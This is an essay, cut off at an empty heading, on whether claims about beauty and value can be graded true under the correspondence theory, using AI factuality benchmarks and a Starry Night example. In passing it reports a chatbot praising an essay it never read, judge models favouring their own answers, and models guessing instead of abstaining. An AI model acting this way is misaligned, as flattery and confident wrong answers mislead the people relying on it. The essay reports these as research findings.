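# Whether statements about beauty, emotion and value can be graded as true under the correspondence theory

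## What a truth grade needs, and what the correspondence theory says

Under the correspondence theory of truth, a statement is true if and only if it corresponds to a fact. Versions of the theory go back to Aristotle, and G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell gave it its modern form around 1910. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* cites a 2009 survey of faculty at 99 leading philosophy departments in which 50.8% accepted or leaned toward the theory, about twice the share of its nearest rival.

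The theory also seems to fit how people grade an AI system. A grader takes a sentence from the system, checks it against the facts, and marks it right or wrong. This works well enough for dates and capital cities. But AI output also includes claims that a painting is beautiful or that a museum ought to change its policy, and it is much less clear what a grader should check these against. Perhaps such claims can be given the same kind of grade, or perhaps they need a different account of truth, such as one on which truth depends on the mind making the evaluation.

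### Eight statements about one painting

An invented example will help. Suppose a user asks an AI system about Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and gets a paragraph with these eight statements in it:

1. Van Gogh painted *The Starry Night* in June 1889.
2. It hangs in the Museum of Modern Art in New York.
3. He painted it on wood.
4. He was in distress in those months.
5. The painting is anguished.
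6. It is beautiful.
7. It is better than a beginner's copy.
8. The museum ought to lend it more often.

MoMA's own record, *1880–1950*, dates the picture to June 1889 and gives the medium as oil on canvas, so the statement about the date is true and the one about wood is false. The statement about where the painting hangs is true while it is on a wall there and false while it is out on loan. The last three statements are evaluative because, taken literally, they ascribe beauty, merit or an obligation. "The painting is anguished" is harder to classify, because it applies an emotion word to a canvas, which has no emotions.

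### Two definitions and two rivals

A truthbearer is anything that can be true or false. Sentences are one candidate, but many philosophers prefer propositions (what someone asserts by using a sentence on a given occasion), because the same sentence can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. Romero (2026), in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, adds that whether an inscription is faint or in blue ink has no bearing on its truth. Questions, commands and exclamations assert nothing, so they are not truthbearers. A truthmaker is the part of reality that makes a truthbearer true.

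The correspondence theory has two standard definitions of truth. On the simpler one, a statement is true if and only if it corresponds to a fact, and false if it corresponds to none. On the other, a statement is true if and only if it corresponds to a state of affairs that obtains, and false if it corresponds to one that does not. "He painted it on wood" is false on the first definition because it corresponds to no fact, and false on the second because the state of affairs it corresponds to, the painting's being on wood, does not obtain.

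The difference matters to a grader. Taken literally, the simpler definition makes anything without a matching fact false, including tables and dogs. Its defenders can restrict it to truthbearers, but they then have to explain what a truthbearer is. The definition by states of affairs leaves room for a third mark, "neither true nor false", but it requires a belief in states of affairs that don't obtain, such as snow's being green, which some philosophers find hard to accept.

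The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) sketches a common modern account of how a proposition corresponds to a fact. Propositions and facts both have parts, and they correspond when they have the same structure with the same parts in the same places. The proposition that *The Starry Night* is on canvas has two parts, the painting and the property of being on canvas. The world contains a fact with just those parts, ⟨*The Starry Night*, being on canvas⟩, so the proposition is true. Negative and general truths fit this account badly, and many defenders now settle for a looser pairing of whole truthbearers with whole states of affairs. But the account does show where the trouble with beauty lies. We need a view about beauty to decide whether the world contains ⟨*The Starry Night*, beauty⟩, because no definition of truth can settle that.

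Deflationists think the word "true" needs much less than this. They start from a schema:

'p' is true if and only if p.

For instance, "*The Starry Night* is on canvas" is true if and only if *The Starry Night* is on canvas. Correspondence theorists accept that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) presents the dispute as being about whether there is more to truth than the instances of the schema. Deflationists think there isn't. They hold that calling a statement true adds nothing of substance to asserting it, and that the word "true" is useful mainly in generalisations like "Everything Smith says is true", where the speaker can't list what Smith says. Correspondence theorists think the instances need explaining, and they explain them by appealing to facts. This difference matters a lot for evaluative statements. "'*The Starry Night* is beautiful'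 is true if and only if *The Starry Night* is beautiful" looks like as good an instance as any other. So a deflationist who is willing to call the painting beautiful can call the statement true without having to find a special fact of beauty.

On the coherence theory, a belief is true if and only if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs, so truth depends on how beliefs relate to each other rather than to the world. Russell objected that one could build a coherent system around the false statement "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder". Raatikainen, in *Truth and Theories of Truth*, calls this objection devastating to a theory that requires only coherence, but notes that it is controversial whether any leading coherence theorist held such a theory. Defenders can instead require coherence with a particular set of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of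 Truth* lists candidates ranging from what actual people now believe to what an omniscient being would believe.

A grader who compares an AI statement with an encyclopedia uses the encyclopedia as evidence of how things are, and would change the grade on learning that the encyclopedia was wrong. Checking whether one text agrees with another therefore doesn't by itself make the grader a coherence theorist.

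### True is not the same as checkable

A statement can be true even if nobody can ever verify it. Van Gogh either sneezed on the day he finished *The Starry Night* or he didn't, though presumably no evidence survives either way. Raatikainen uses lost truths about the distant past to object to theories that define truth by verification. *The Useful Idea of Truth*, an essay from the LessWrong forum, gives a clearer example. Because the universe is expanding, a photon sent into the void between galaxies eventually crosses a horizon beyond which nothing that happens to it could ever affect an observation on Earth. The statement "the photon still exists" remains true after that. Whether things continue to exist past the horizon could matter in practice, since nobody would send a colony ship that far if they thought that ships vanish there.

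Evidence can also be misleading. Romero, who wants to score scientific claims between 0 and 1 by their closeness to the facts, imagines a quantity whose actual value is 100 units and a miscalibrated instrument that reads 110. On a scale of 100 units, the claim "110" scores 1 and the correct claim "100" scores 0.9. Recalibrating the instrument swaps the scores, though the quantity has not changed. Similarly, an AI statement's mark depends on its reference answer, the answer or source the grader compares it with, so the mark is an estimate of truth. A grader also shouldn't give a zero for lack of evidence. On Romero's account, a claim that nobody can assess gets no score, so marking the claim about the sneeze "false" would be a mistake.

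### What a grade requires

So a truth grade needs four things:

- The statement has a definite content.
- There is a condition under which that content is true.
- Something settles whether the condition holds.
- The grader can reach evidence about it.

The statement about the sneeze lacks only evidence. Other statements lack content, and this isn't always obvious. *The Useful Idea of Truth* describes a literature professor who teaches that an author, Elaine, is a "post-utopian", and who marks students wrong if they deny it. The marking is consistent, but the word may have no content if the professor merely memorised it from another professor. But if many professors sorted unfamiliar authors the same way without consulting each other, they would be detecting something, even if none of them could define it. A critic's vocabulary could likewise have content or lack it.

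Even a plain-looking statement can require a grader to choose a reading before grading it. "He was in distress in those months" sounds like an ordinary historical claim, and the MoMA account of the picture mentions the painter's "emotional suffering" at the asylum in Saint-Rémy, but "those months" is ambiguous. An editors' note to a letter that van Gogh wrote around the start of June 1889 records his doctor's report that he was better and spent whole days drawing in the garden. According to the notes to van Gogh's correspondence, his next attack probably came on 16 or 17 July, after he had made the painting. In August, as the Van Gogh Letters show, he told his brother that he was "very deeply distressed" at the attacks' return. The statement is true if "those months" means the summer of 1889, but the evidence is much more mixed if it means the few weeks around the painting.

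Before an AI system's sentences can be graded as true, there is a question of whether they have any content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that they do not. In their example, "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, is true if the speaker means tall for a five-year-old and false if the speaker means tall for a human being. They argue that language models have no intentions that could fix the comparison. They count predicates of taste among the words that depend on intentions in this way, and extend the argument to all words. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, disagree. On their view, the theory that covers human language, with its social conventions, also covers chatbots, so a chatbot's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning whether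 or not the chatbot has a mind.

This dispute matters less than it may seem, at least for the Madrid example. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that people can acquire true beliefs from such outputs, and a grader can grade the proposition that an ordinary reader would take the sentence to express. "Beautiful" may be harder to grade. If its content depends on a speaker's standard, meaning the tastes or values by which a person judges, the reader has to guess whose standard applies, and the AI system may not have one.

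A truth grade also applies to the content of a statement, not to how the system arrived at it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that correspondence determines what a statement must match to be true, but leaves open how a system gets there. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) builds a similar idea into a formal model, in which a human inquirer and a language model each produce a set of propositions and the same world is the truthmaker for both. Stone and Stojnić describe a case where ChatGPT called a writer's essay "a stunning piece" without having retrieved it. This flattery was a good reason not to trust the system, but the essay may still have been stunning.

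### Three ways to depend on a mind

People often say that beauty can't be graded because it is "in the mind". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* calls mind-dependence a tricky notion and gives the example of cars, which exist because creatures with minds designed them, although a parked car goes on existing whatever anyone thinks. Apart from this causal dependence, "in the mind" can mean at least three things.

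A statement about a mind, such as "He was in distress", can be objectively true. Searle observes in *Searle vs Lawson* that pains and itches exist only insofar as someone experiences them, but whether a patient is in pain is still not a matter of opinion. Van Inwagen (2013) argues in *Philosophy, politics, and objective truth* that what a statement is about makes it true or false. "I feel vaguely uneasy" is about the speaker's state of mind, so that state makes it true, and its truth is no less objective as a result.

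Alternatively, a property may *consist in* the responses of minds. A boring lecture is one that bores its listeners or would bore them. If beauty is like this, as the view called response-dependence holds, then whether *The Starry Night* is beautiful depends on how certain people respond or would respond to it.

The most radical claim is that truth itself depends on who assesses the statement. The same content, that *The Starry Night* is beautiful, would be true as Ann assesses it and false as Ben does, and no further fact would decide between them.

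The correspondence theory, as defined, rules out only this variation between assessors. The definition "x corresponds to some fact" relates a truthbearer to a fact and doesn't mention an assessor such as Ann or Ben. Once the content and the world are fixed, there either is such a fact or there isn't, whoever is assessing. One could try to relativise the facts as well, so that there is a fact-for-Ann and a fact-for-Ben, but that would add a term to the definition and produce a different theory. Distress and boredom raise no such difficulty, because facts about minds and how they respond are still facts. The theory has a reputation for requiring a mind-independent world because it has long been associated with metaphysical realism, but neither definition includes that doctrine.

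### The objection that the theory is too narrow

A critic might grant all of this and still think the theory fails for ethics and aesthetics. The critic argues that some moral statements are surely true, but reality contains no moral facts for them to correspond to, so moral truth, at least, can't be correspondence. Much the same argument applies to beauty.

There are four replies on behalf of the correspondence theory, and one proposal that gives up on it as a general account:

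- Evaluative statements are not truth-apt, i.e. not capable of being true or false at all; they express attitudes.
- They are truth-apt, but they claim facts that don't exist, and so they are all false.
- Some are true, and correspond to facts of another kind, such as facts about people's responses.
- Some are true, and correspond to evaluative facts, which exist after all.
- Some are true, but truth in ethics or aesthetics is a different property from truth in, say, chemistry.

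Truth relativism holds that Ann and Ben can assess the same content differently and both be right, which is a further departure from the correspondence theory.

Valid arguments that mix evaluative and factual statements are a problem for several of these views. Suppose that any beautiful painting in the Museum of Modern Art ought to travel more. *The Starry Night* is in the museum, and it is beautiful, so it ought to travel more. The argument is plainly valid, and the usual explanation of validity is that true premises guarantee a true conclusion. That explanation seems to need a single kind of truth that applies to statements about both the painting's location and its beauty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers take such arguments to refute the view that evaluative statements are not truth-apt. Such arguments also seem to count against the view that there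 are separate kinds of truth.

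## How AI statements are graded against facts

Researchers who check long answers from AI systems usually split each answer into single claims, select the claims that can be checked, find a source or reference answer for each one, mark the claims, and combine the marks into a score.

### From an answer to a score

Graders first split a statement into separate claims because a sentence can be partly right. "Van Gogh painted *The Starry Night* on wood in June 1889" has the right date and the wrong material. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had AI systems write biographies and found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information that it didn't. They therefore graded "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information.

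A sentence can be split into too many claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes how an earlier method turned a single sentence about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The last two express roughly the same opinion, so a grader who scores all four claims counts that opinion twice.

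Song and colleagues select only claims that describe a single event or state, with any details of time and place a checker needs. They ignore advice, fiction and subjective opinions because they think methods that try to check everything can penalise a model unfairly. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which speeds up their procedure, also excludes personal experiences, hypotheticals and instructions.

Min and colleagues check claims against Wikipedia, while Song and colleagues search Google for each claim and keep up to ten results. Human annotators who checked 320 claims using Google results judged that the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for 42%. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one category, "unsupported". As a result, a claim that nobody could confirm lowers the score as much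 as a false one.

The simplest score is the one in *FActScore*, the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. But a system could get full marks on that measure with one safe sentence, so Song and colleagues also reward coverage. Let S be the number of supported claims, C the number of checkable claims in the answer, and K the number that a full answer should contain (they use the median across all the models' answers). Then:

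- precision P = S / C
- recall R = S / K, with a maximum of 1
- score = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses this as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the model that runs it.

### What to do with the opinions

Now take the eight statements about *The Starry Night*. Assume that the painting is on the museum's wall and that "those months" means the summer of 1889. Then the statements about the date, the location and the distress are true and the one about wood is false, so three out of four are right. The other four say that the painting is anguished, that it is beautiful, that it is better than a beginner's copy, and that the museum ought to lend it more often. A grader has at least four options for these:

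| Treatment of the other four statements | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 3 ÷ 4 | 75% |
| Count each as a failure | 3 ÷ 8 | 37.5% |
| Give each half a mark | (3 + 2) ÷ 8 | 62.5% |
| Count each as a pass | (3 + 4) ÷ 8 | 87.5% |

Passing these statements instead of failing them raises the score by 50 points. Correcting the mistake about wood adds 25 points if only four statements count and 12.5 if all eight do. If opinions pass, a system can also raise its score by adding more of them. Eight more compliments to the painting would bring the score to 15 out of 16, or about 94%.

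Leaving opinions out removes that incentive. If a full answer should contain six checkable claims, this paragraph has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.5, so its score under Song and colleagues' formula is 0.6. Adding compliments would not raise that score.

Methods for grading AI statements have handled opinions in different ways. *VERISCORE* leaves them out. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they contain few "debatable or subjective" statements, but some still appeared and were counted as unsupported. Of 30 unsupported claims they examined from PerplexityAI, a system with web search, five were subjective. One predicted that an actor's achievements would prove as heroic as his characters'. PerplexityAI had apparently copied this from Wikipedia, which quotes a *Guardian* writer. The claim would have been true and easy to check if PerplexityAI had attributed it to that writer.

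The effect on the scores was small in that case. About 11% of PerplexityAI's claims were unsupported, so if the sample was typical, opinions made up only about 2% of all its claims. In a paragraph about a painting, opinions can easily make up half of the claims.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests AI models on 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, which Lin and colleagues say can be read as the probability that the answer is true. A "subjective" answer, such as that if you fly the US flag at night, you should display it properly, gets 0.5. "I have no comment" gets 1.0. The headline percentages count every answer that scores 0.5 or above as truthful, including the subjective ones.

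The meaning of the 0.5 is unclear. An opinion that can't be true or false doesn't have a 50% chance of being true, and if opinions can be true or false, there is no reason why the chance should always be 50%. Lin and colleagues also count a claim as false if it is true only within a belief system, such as the claim that Libras have friendly personalities. A grader who thinks paintings are beautiful only according to some tradition could use this rule to give "It is beautiful" a 0 instead.

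Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, let opinions pass without factual support. They have models answer from a document in the prompt and use other language models as judges. The instructions they chose for two of the three judges include a label for sentences that need no factual support, such as opinions, greetings and questions. An answer counts as accurate if the document supports every claim that needs support. Given a suitable document about van Gogh, the paragraph on *The Starry Night* would fail because of its error about the wood. If someone corrected that error, the paragraph would pass with its opinions unchanged.

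*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) keeps this rule, and something similar happens in another of its tests. A model asked to describe a mural by Kay Rosen wrote that two yellow letters were "cleverly forming the word 'HI'". The judge failed the description only because it got the colour and position of the artist's name wrong. The judge's explanation doesn't mention "cleverly".

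### Tests that avoid opinions altogether

Many recent benchmarks contain only short questions with one right answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 such questions. The paper argues that this narrower scope makes factuality much easier to measure, but leaves open whether a model that does better on short questions also does better in long answers. According to *HalluLens* (2025), each SimpleQA question must have a single answer that is supported by evidence and doesn't change over time.

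Cheng and colleagues set similar conditions for their short questions. "Who was the US president in 1995?" is acceptable because the date fixes the answer. If annotators find that sources disagree about an answer, they mark it inaccurate, and the question is then repaired or discarded. For the long answers based on documents, prompt writers were told to avoid analysis of tone and of what an author intended. This would presumably exclude a question about whether a text is anguished.

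These tests exclude opinions, but that is not evidence that opinions can't be true. The same rules exclude disputed history and anything likely to change next year, and nobody infers that those claims have no truth value. The rules also exclude judgments like "better than a beginner's copy", which hardly anyone would dispute.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, add a penalty for guessing. They work at Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, and their benchmark has 6,000 questions with short, exact answers. They tell each model that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. If c answers are correct, p partially correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains a times, then:

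- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. When the benchmark came out, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both had an accuracy of 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. GPT-5 therefore got about 49% of all the questions wrong, and Grok 4 about 39%. Subtracting these percentages from each model's accuracy gives an index of roughly −10 for GPT-5 and 0 for Grok 4.

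Some other models guessed far less. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16%, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it got about 22% of all the questions wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36% and one of the lowest hallucination rates. These rates make sense only for questions with an answer the model could know. To extend them to beauty, a grader would first have to decide whether questions about beauty have such answers.

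### When the reference answer is wrong

A grader uses the reference answer as a stand-in for the fact, but the reference answer is sometimes wrong. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found incorrect reference answers in SimpleQA, as well as ambiguous questions and conflicting sources. After they removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and made some other cuts, 1,218 questions were left. They then dropped 145 of these, about 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed.

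They also replaced some exact figures with ranges. The reference answer for the longitude of Lilongwe is 33.7738, but a grader should now accept anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. Adding these ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions, although neither the model nor the facts had changed.

Sometimes the source is wrong. In one case that Min and colleagues examined, the text of a Wikipedia page said a film had won its director several awards, while a table on Wikipedia correctly showed one. A source can also become outdated after someone writes the answer key. A grader using a key that places *The Starry Night* in the Museum of Modern Art will still mark that statement as true after the painting leaves on loan. For their search test, Cheng and colleagues keep only questions whose answers three raters expect to stay the same for five years, but the raters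 could be wrong.

People also dispute the labels. Lin and colleagues gave an outside researcher 100 of their questions, each with one true and one false answer, and the researcher chose the answer labelled false 7% of the time. Some of these choices were probably slips. After reviewing them, Lin and colleagues estimated that people who had read the instructions would disagree with the labels on 2–6% of questions, and they doubted that anyone could reduce disagreement below 0.5% for such informal questions. Some disagreement is therefore normal even when everyone accepts that a question has a factual answer.

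### What the correspondence theory contributes

Under the correspondence theory, an answer key that lists "wood" for a painting on canvas is wrong because it doesn't match the painting, no matter how many graders use it. But the theory doesn't include a method for finding such mistakes. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Brett Reynolds explains what finding them requires. Reynolds considers an output answerable to something to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws.

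A mismatch can have that effect through records, measurements, checks or practical failures. Reynolds gives the example of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A mistake can come to light in far more ways if the sentence comes from a calibrated instrument with logs and standards than if a language model writes it because such numbers are common in lab reports. The sentence has the same truth condition in both cases.

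For a system to catch and repair a new mistake, Reynolds thinks that five conditions have to hold. Here "system" covers the model together with its tools, records and human reviewers. Applied to the claim about wood, they are:

- Information about the painting reaches the system, for instance through the museum's record.
- The system can register that the record and the answer disagree.
- The check doesn't just repeat the original error, as a second model with the same bad training data might.
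- The disagreement is specific enough to show what needs changing.
- The answer then changes for the better, and early enough to matter.

Any of these conditions can fail. A search tool with an out-of-date index may return an outdated record. If a monitor correctly reports that a thermometer has drifted and everyone ignores it, only the last condition fails. Failure of the third is a concern for benchmarks, since language models now do most of the marking. Jacovi and colleagues found that judge models generally scored their own answers higher than other models' answers, by about 3% on average, so the team used three different judges.

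All five conditions assume that we know what the target is. For the claim about wood, it is the material that van Gogh painted on. A museum record, a critic or an opinion poll might expose a mistake in "It is beautiful", but we can't say which until we know what the statement would be mistaken about. Reynolds points out that training on human ratings can make a model very good at tracking what raters approve of while its statements about the world get less accurate. The raters' approval is clearly the wrong target for a claim about wood, but whether it is also wrong for a claim about beauty depends on what beauty is.

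### Does grading need the theory?

One objection is that graders compare a statement only with other statements, such as a record, a web page or an answer key, and never with a fact. In a related argument, *Truth Machines* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023) concludes that a model that predicts text from its training data cannot use the correspondence model of truth, because it has no procedure for verification. The paper's example is a machine trained only on European texts from before 1500, which would still place the Earth at the centre of the universe. The paper also stresses that the "ground truth" developers test against is partly a product of the developers' own decisions.

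The objection is correct for some tests. Jacovi and colleagues require a model to follow the document in the prompt even where outside knowledge conflicts with it. If the document wrongly said that *The Starry Night* was painted on wood, the answer "on wood" would pass. Min and colleagues also state that they measure whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is "globally true or false".

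It is weaker as a general argument. The museum's record presumably says "oil on canvas" because someone examined the painting, and a conservator who examined it again could overturn the record. Comparing a statement with the record is therefore an indirect way of comparing it with the painting. The machine trained on old texts would be wrong about the universe, as a correspondence theorist would say. Munn and colleagues' example shows that the machine can't check its statements, which is a separate matter from whether they are true. Many current systems can also search the web, run code or take in images, so they have some ways of checking statements that this machine lacks.

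*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to grade claims without any outside source. The method estimates whether a claim is factual by comparing the probabilities a language model assigns to its wording under two conditions, one describing factual statements and the other non-factual ones. The researchers tried it on the same statements in eight languages. It ranked a true claim above a false one about 78% of the time in English but only 58% in Hindi (chance is 50%). Translation doesn't change the facts, so the method must be measuring something other than truth. The researchers could discover this only because they had true and false labels that didn't come from the model's probabilities.

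The other objection is that a deflationist could run all of these tests unchanged. To mark "He painted it on wood", a grader has to find out whether he painted it on wood, which does not require a theory of truth. The final score, "three of the four claims are true", is the sort of generalisation that deflationists keep the word "true" for. They can also explain that an answer key listing wood needs correcting because the painting is on canvas.

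This objection seems right, and Reynolds also treats the account of routes as compatible with deflationism. The success of factual grading is evidence against the view that truth is the same as matching the reference answer, but it gives no reason to prefer the correspondence theory to deflationism.

The two views differ on statements that most benchmarks leave out, such as "It is beautiful", because only a correspondence theorist has to decide whether there are facts about beauty before grading that statement.

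## The view that beauty and value are facts

Realists about beauty hold that there are facts about it that don't depend on anyone's responses. For a realist, "*The Starry Night* is beautiful" works like "*The Starry Night* is on canvas", because the painting either has the property or lacks it. Error theorists read the sentence about beauty the same way but think nothing is beautiful, so they mark it false.

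### The evidence from how people talk

Realists usually begin with ordinary talk and thought. Evers, in *Aesthetic non-naturalism*, borrows a list of considerations that philosophers have used to defend realism in ethics. Applied to beauty, they are:

- "It is beautiful" has the same grammar as "It is rectangular".
- People say that a painting is beautiful, without adding "for Sara" or "relative to this framework".
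- They argue about whether it is.
- They claim knowledge, as in "I know that the Alhambra is beautiful".
- Their pleasure in a beautiful thing seems to them merited by the thing, unlike the pain of a stubbed toe.
- They reject some judgements as mistaken, even judgements that fit the speaker's own standard.

Evers has doubts only about the last of these, because most people surveyed deny that judgements of beauty are objective, although most philosophers of art accept it.

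People also admit to past mistakes about beauty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) points out that most of us think our taste has improved since we were younger. If thinking a thing beautiful made it beautiful, our earlier opinions couldn't have been wrong. The entry also rejects the idea that realists are the arrogant side, because someone who holds that no judgement of beauty is better than any other can never admit to having got one wrong.

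This evidence for realism is not very strong. "The soup is delicious" has the same grammar, and people argue about soup too. Don Loeb has argued that considerations like these would also favour realism about food, which many readers will take as a reason to distrust them. Evers accepts the comparison, thinks realism about food is more plausible than people suppose, and expects realism about the various kinds of value to be either true of all of them or false of all of them. But one could accept all that and conclude that it is false of all of them. It is also unclear how much matching common sense supports a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a widespread intuition that a ball shot out of a curved tube will keep curving. The ball will in fact go straight, and nobody treats the intuition as evidence against Newton's physics.

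Malcolm Budd's comparison, which Evers quotes, is harder to dismiss. Budd scrambles a few notes together in about a minute, titles them *Better Than the Art of Fugue*, and says it would be absurd to deny that Bach's *Art of Fugue* is the finer piece. Bach's work has artistically admirable properties that Budd's lacks, and Budd's has none that could make up for them, so we don't need to weigh one virtue against another.

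"It is better than a beginner's copy" has the same form, and Budd's argument is a good reason to mark it true. But the argument supports little beyond comparisons between works of very unequal quality, and a painting can be better than a beginner's copy without being beautiful. Budd also concludes only that Bach's superiority doesn't depend on any individual. That is compatible with response-dependence, on which being finer might consist in how suitable listeners respond.

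### Natural facts, or facts of their own kind

Realists disagree about what sort of fact beauty would be. Naturalists think value is a property the sciences could study. In ethics, for example, a utilitarian might identify what we ought to do with what produces the most happiness. On that view, "The museum ought to lend it more often" is true if more frequent loans would produce more happiness than the alternatives, which a grader could in principle investigate.

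Non-naturalists think that value is a property of its own kind. As Evers defines the view, beauty has no causal role, and the judgement that something is beautiful isn't empirical. Few philosophers of art explicitly hold this. Eddy Zemach, for instance, thinks that "It is beautiful" is true if and only if beauty really characterises the object, and he rejects the idea that beauty is a tendency to cause responses. His realism leaves open whether beauty is a natural property.

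In *The Ideal*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore objected to defining the beautiful as whatever has certain effects on our feelings, because the same thing could then be both beautiful and not beautiful. He proposed instead that the beautiful is "that of which the admiring contemplation is good in itself". This definition refers to a mind, since contemplation needs one, but whether the contemplation is good does not depend on whether anyone enjoys it or whether it ever takes place. Moore held that goodness is the one value we can't analyse, and he defined beauty in terms of it.

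Evers offers several reasons for a realist about beauty to be a non-naturalist:

- Calling a thing beautiful evaluates it, and a definition in neutral terms seems to leave the evaluation out.
- Proofs and theories can be beautiful, but they are abstract, so it is hard to see what natural, mind-independent property they could all have.
- Visual beauty depends on how things look. If a blue object looks green, the green matters to its beauty, and how a thing looks probably depends on who is looking.

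Evers doesn't claim that these reasons are decisive. A critic could reply to the point about proofs that "beautiful" has a looser meaning in mathematics. Someone who accepts the point about looks could equally give up realism and hold that beauty depends entirely on observers. Realists can avoid that conclusion by distinguishing the look from its value. Perhaps the painting's blues exist only for creatures with eyes like ours, while the beauty of that look doesn't depend on what anyone feels about it.

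### Dependence without laws

Nothing is just beautiful, with no other properties to make it so. *The Starry Night*, if it is beautiful, is beautiful because of its colours, its brushwork and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as part of what it is to think about beauty at all, and draws three consequences from it:

- Two things that differ aesthetically must also differ in some non-aesthetic way.
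- A thing can't change aesthetically unless it changes in some non-aesthetic way.
- A thing couldn't have been aesthetically different without being different in some non-aesthetic way.

Yet many philosophers think that no useful laws lead from non-aesthetic properties to beauty. Frank Sibley observed that no set of non-aesthetic conditions guarantees that an aesthetic term applies, and Mary Mothersill claimed that there are no laws of taste. Moore had reason to expect this because he thought that most beautiful objects are complex wholes. In his view, a part may be worthless by itself even though the whole would be worse without it, so no single characteristic could make everything that has it beautiful.

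Monroe Beardsley disagreed, and proposed that unity, intensity and complexity make things aesthetically excellent. But even if intensity is always a merit, there seem to be no laws about what makes a painting intense, so the same gap exists between a painting's other features and its intensity.

A grader therefore cannot use a checklist of physical features to settle whether a painting is beautiful. A rubric that awards points for swirling brushwork and for contrasting blues and yellows will also award them to some ugly paintings. However, a grader can demand consistency. If two objects are exactly alike, "It is beautiful" must get the same grade for both. If the grade changes from one year to the next although nothing else has changed, at least one of the grades was wrong.

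Philosophers dispute what counts as "exactly alike". Suppose a beginner made a copy of *The Starry Night* that nobody could tell from the original. Kendall Walton argued that a work's aesthetic properties depend partly on its origin and its relation to other works. On that view, the original could still be better because the two canvases have different histories. Nick Zangwill disputes this. Both can agree that two works can't differ aesthetically unless they also differ in some other way, but a grader who works only from photographs will miss a difference in origin.

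### Four objections, and how good the answers are

Evers sets aside the two most familiar objections to non-natural value because the literature on ethics covers them at length. These are that such value would be very strange and that we would have no way of knowing about it. Four other objections remain.

One objection is that non-naturalists say truths about value are a priori, i.e. knowable without observation, but nobody can tell whether a painting is beautiful without seeing it. Evers replies that we learn by looking how the painting looks, but the further judgement that a thing with this look is beautiful is not empirical. This removes the contradiction, but a grader who knew everything about the look of *The Starry Night* would still have to judge whether it is beautiful, and the reply doesn't explain how anyone could check that judgement.

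Pleasure is harder to explain on this view. We typically judge a thing beautiful because it pleases us, which is puzzling if its beauty has nothing to do with pleasure. Some philosophers hold that aesthetic pleasure represents beauty, much as sight represents shape. Evers thinks this is too controversial to rely on, and makes the weaker point that the pleasure *feels* merited. If an object seems to deserve our pleasure, we will naturally judge it beautiful. This is a good explanation of why people trust their pleasure, but an error theorist could accept it too, because it gives no reason to think they are right to do so.

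The third objection is that people apply "beautiful" to very different things, so they may not all be referring to one property. If somebody kept calling cola "water", we would suspect that they meant something else by the word. Evers's main answer draws on Billy Dunaway's work on moral terms, which in turn draws on David Lewis. On this view, some properties are easier to refer to because they are less artificial, and a word can refer to such a property even if people often misapply it. It helps if people share some general beliefs about beauty, such as that it is valuable and gives us a reason to pay attention to a thing.

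If the property exists, this answer seems reasonable, but it can't prove that the property exists. It would also spare readers from guessing whose standard is behind an AI system's statement that a painting is beautiful, because "beautiful" would refer to the same property whoever used it.

Finally, realists must explain why so many people miss beauty if it is a fact. Elizabeth Tropman, another defender of realism, attributes this to a lack of patience, exposure or sensibility. That may explain disagreement about a long novel or a difficult quartet, but Evers doubts that it explains disagreement about wallpaper, vases and plain colours. Evers adds that pleasure can mislead us, because it can feel merited when no beauty is present or fail to arise when beauty is present.

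This is the least satisfying of the four answers, because it weakens the second. Evers accepts that people can differ in their pleasure at a simple colour without any lapse of attention or training. Suppose Ann and Ben both look carefully at the yellow of the stars, and Ann enjoys it but Ben doesn't. At most one of them is right about whether it is beautiful, but both have the same kind of evidence, and Evers's account gives them no way to work out whose is misleading. This is consistent with realism, since there can be facts that we are bad at detecting. But the more often pleasure misleads people, the less it can support any particular judgement of beauty.

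### Error theory

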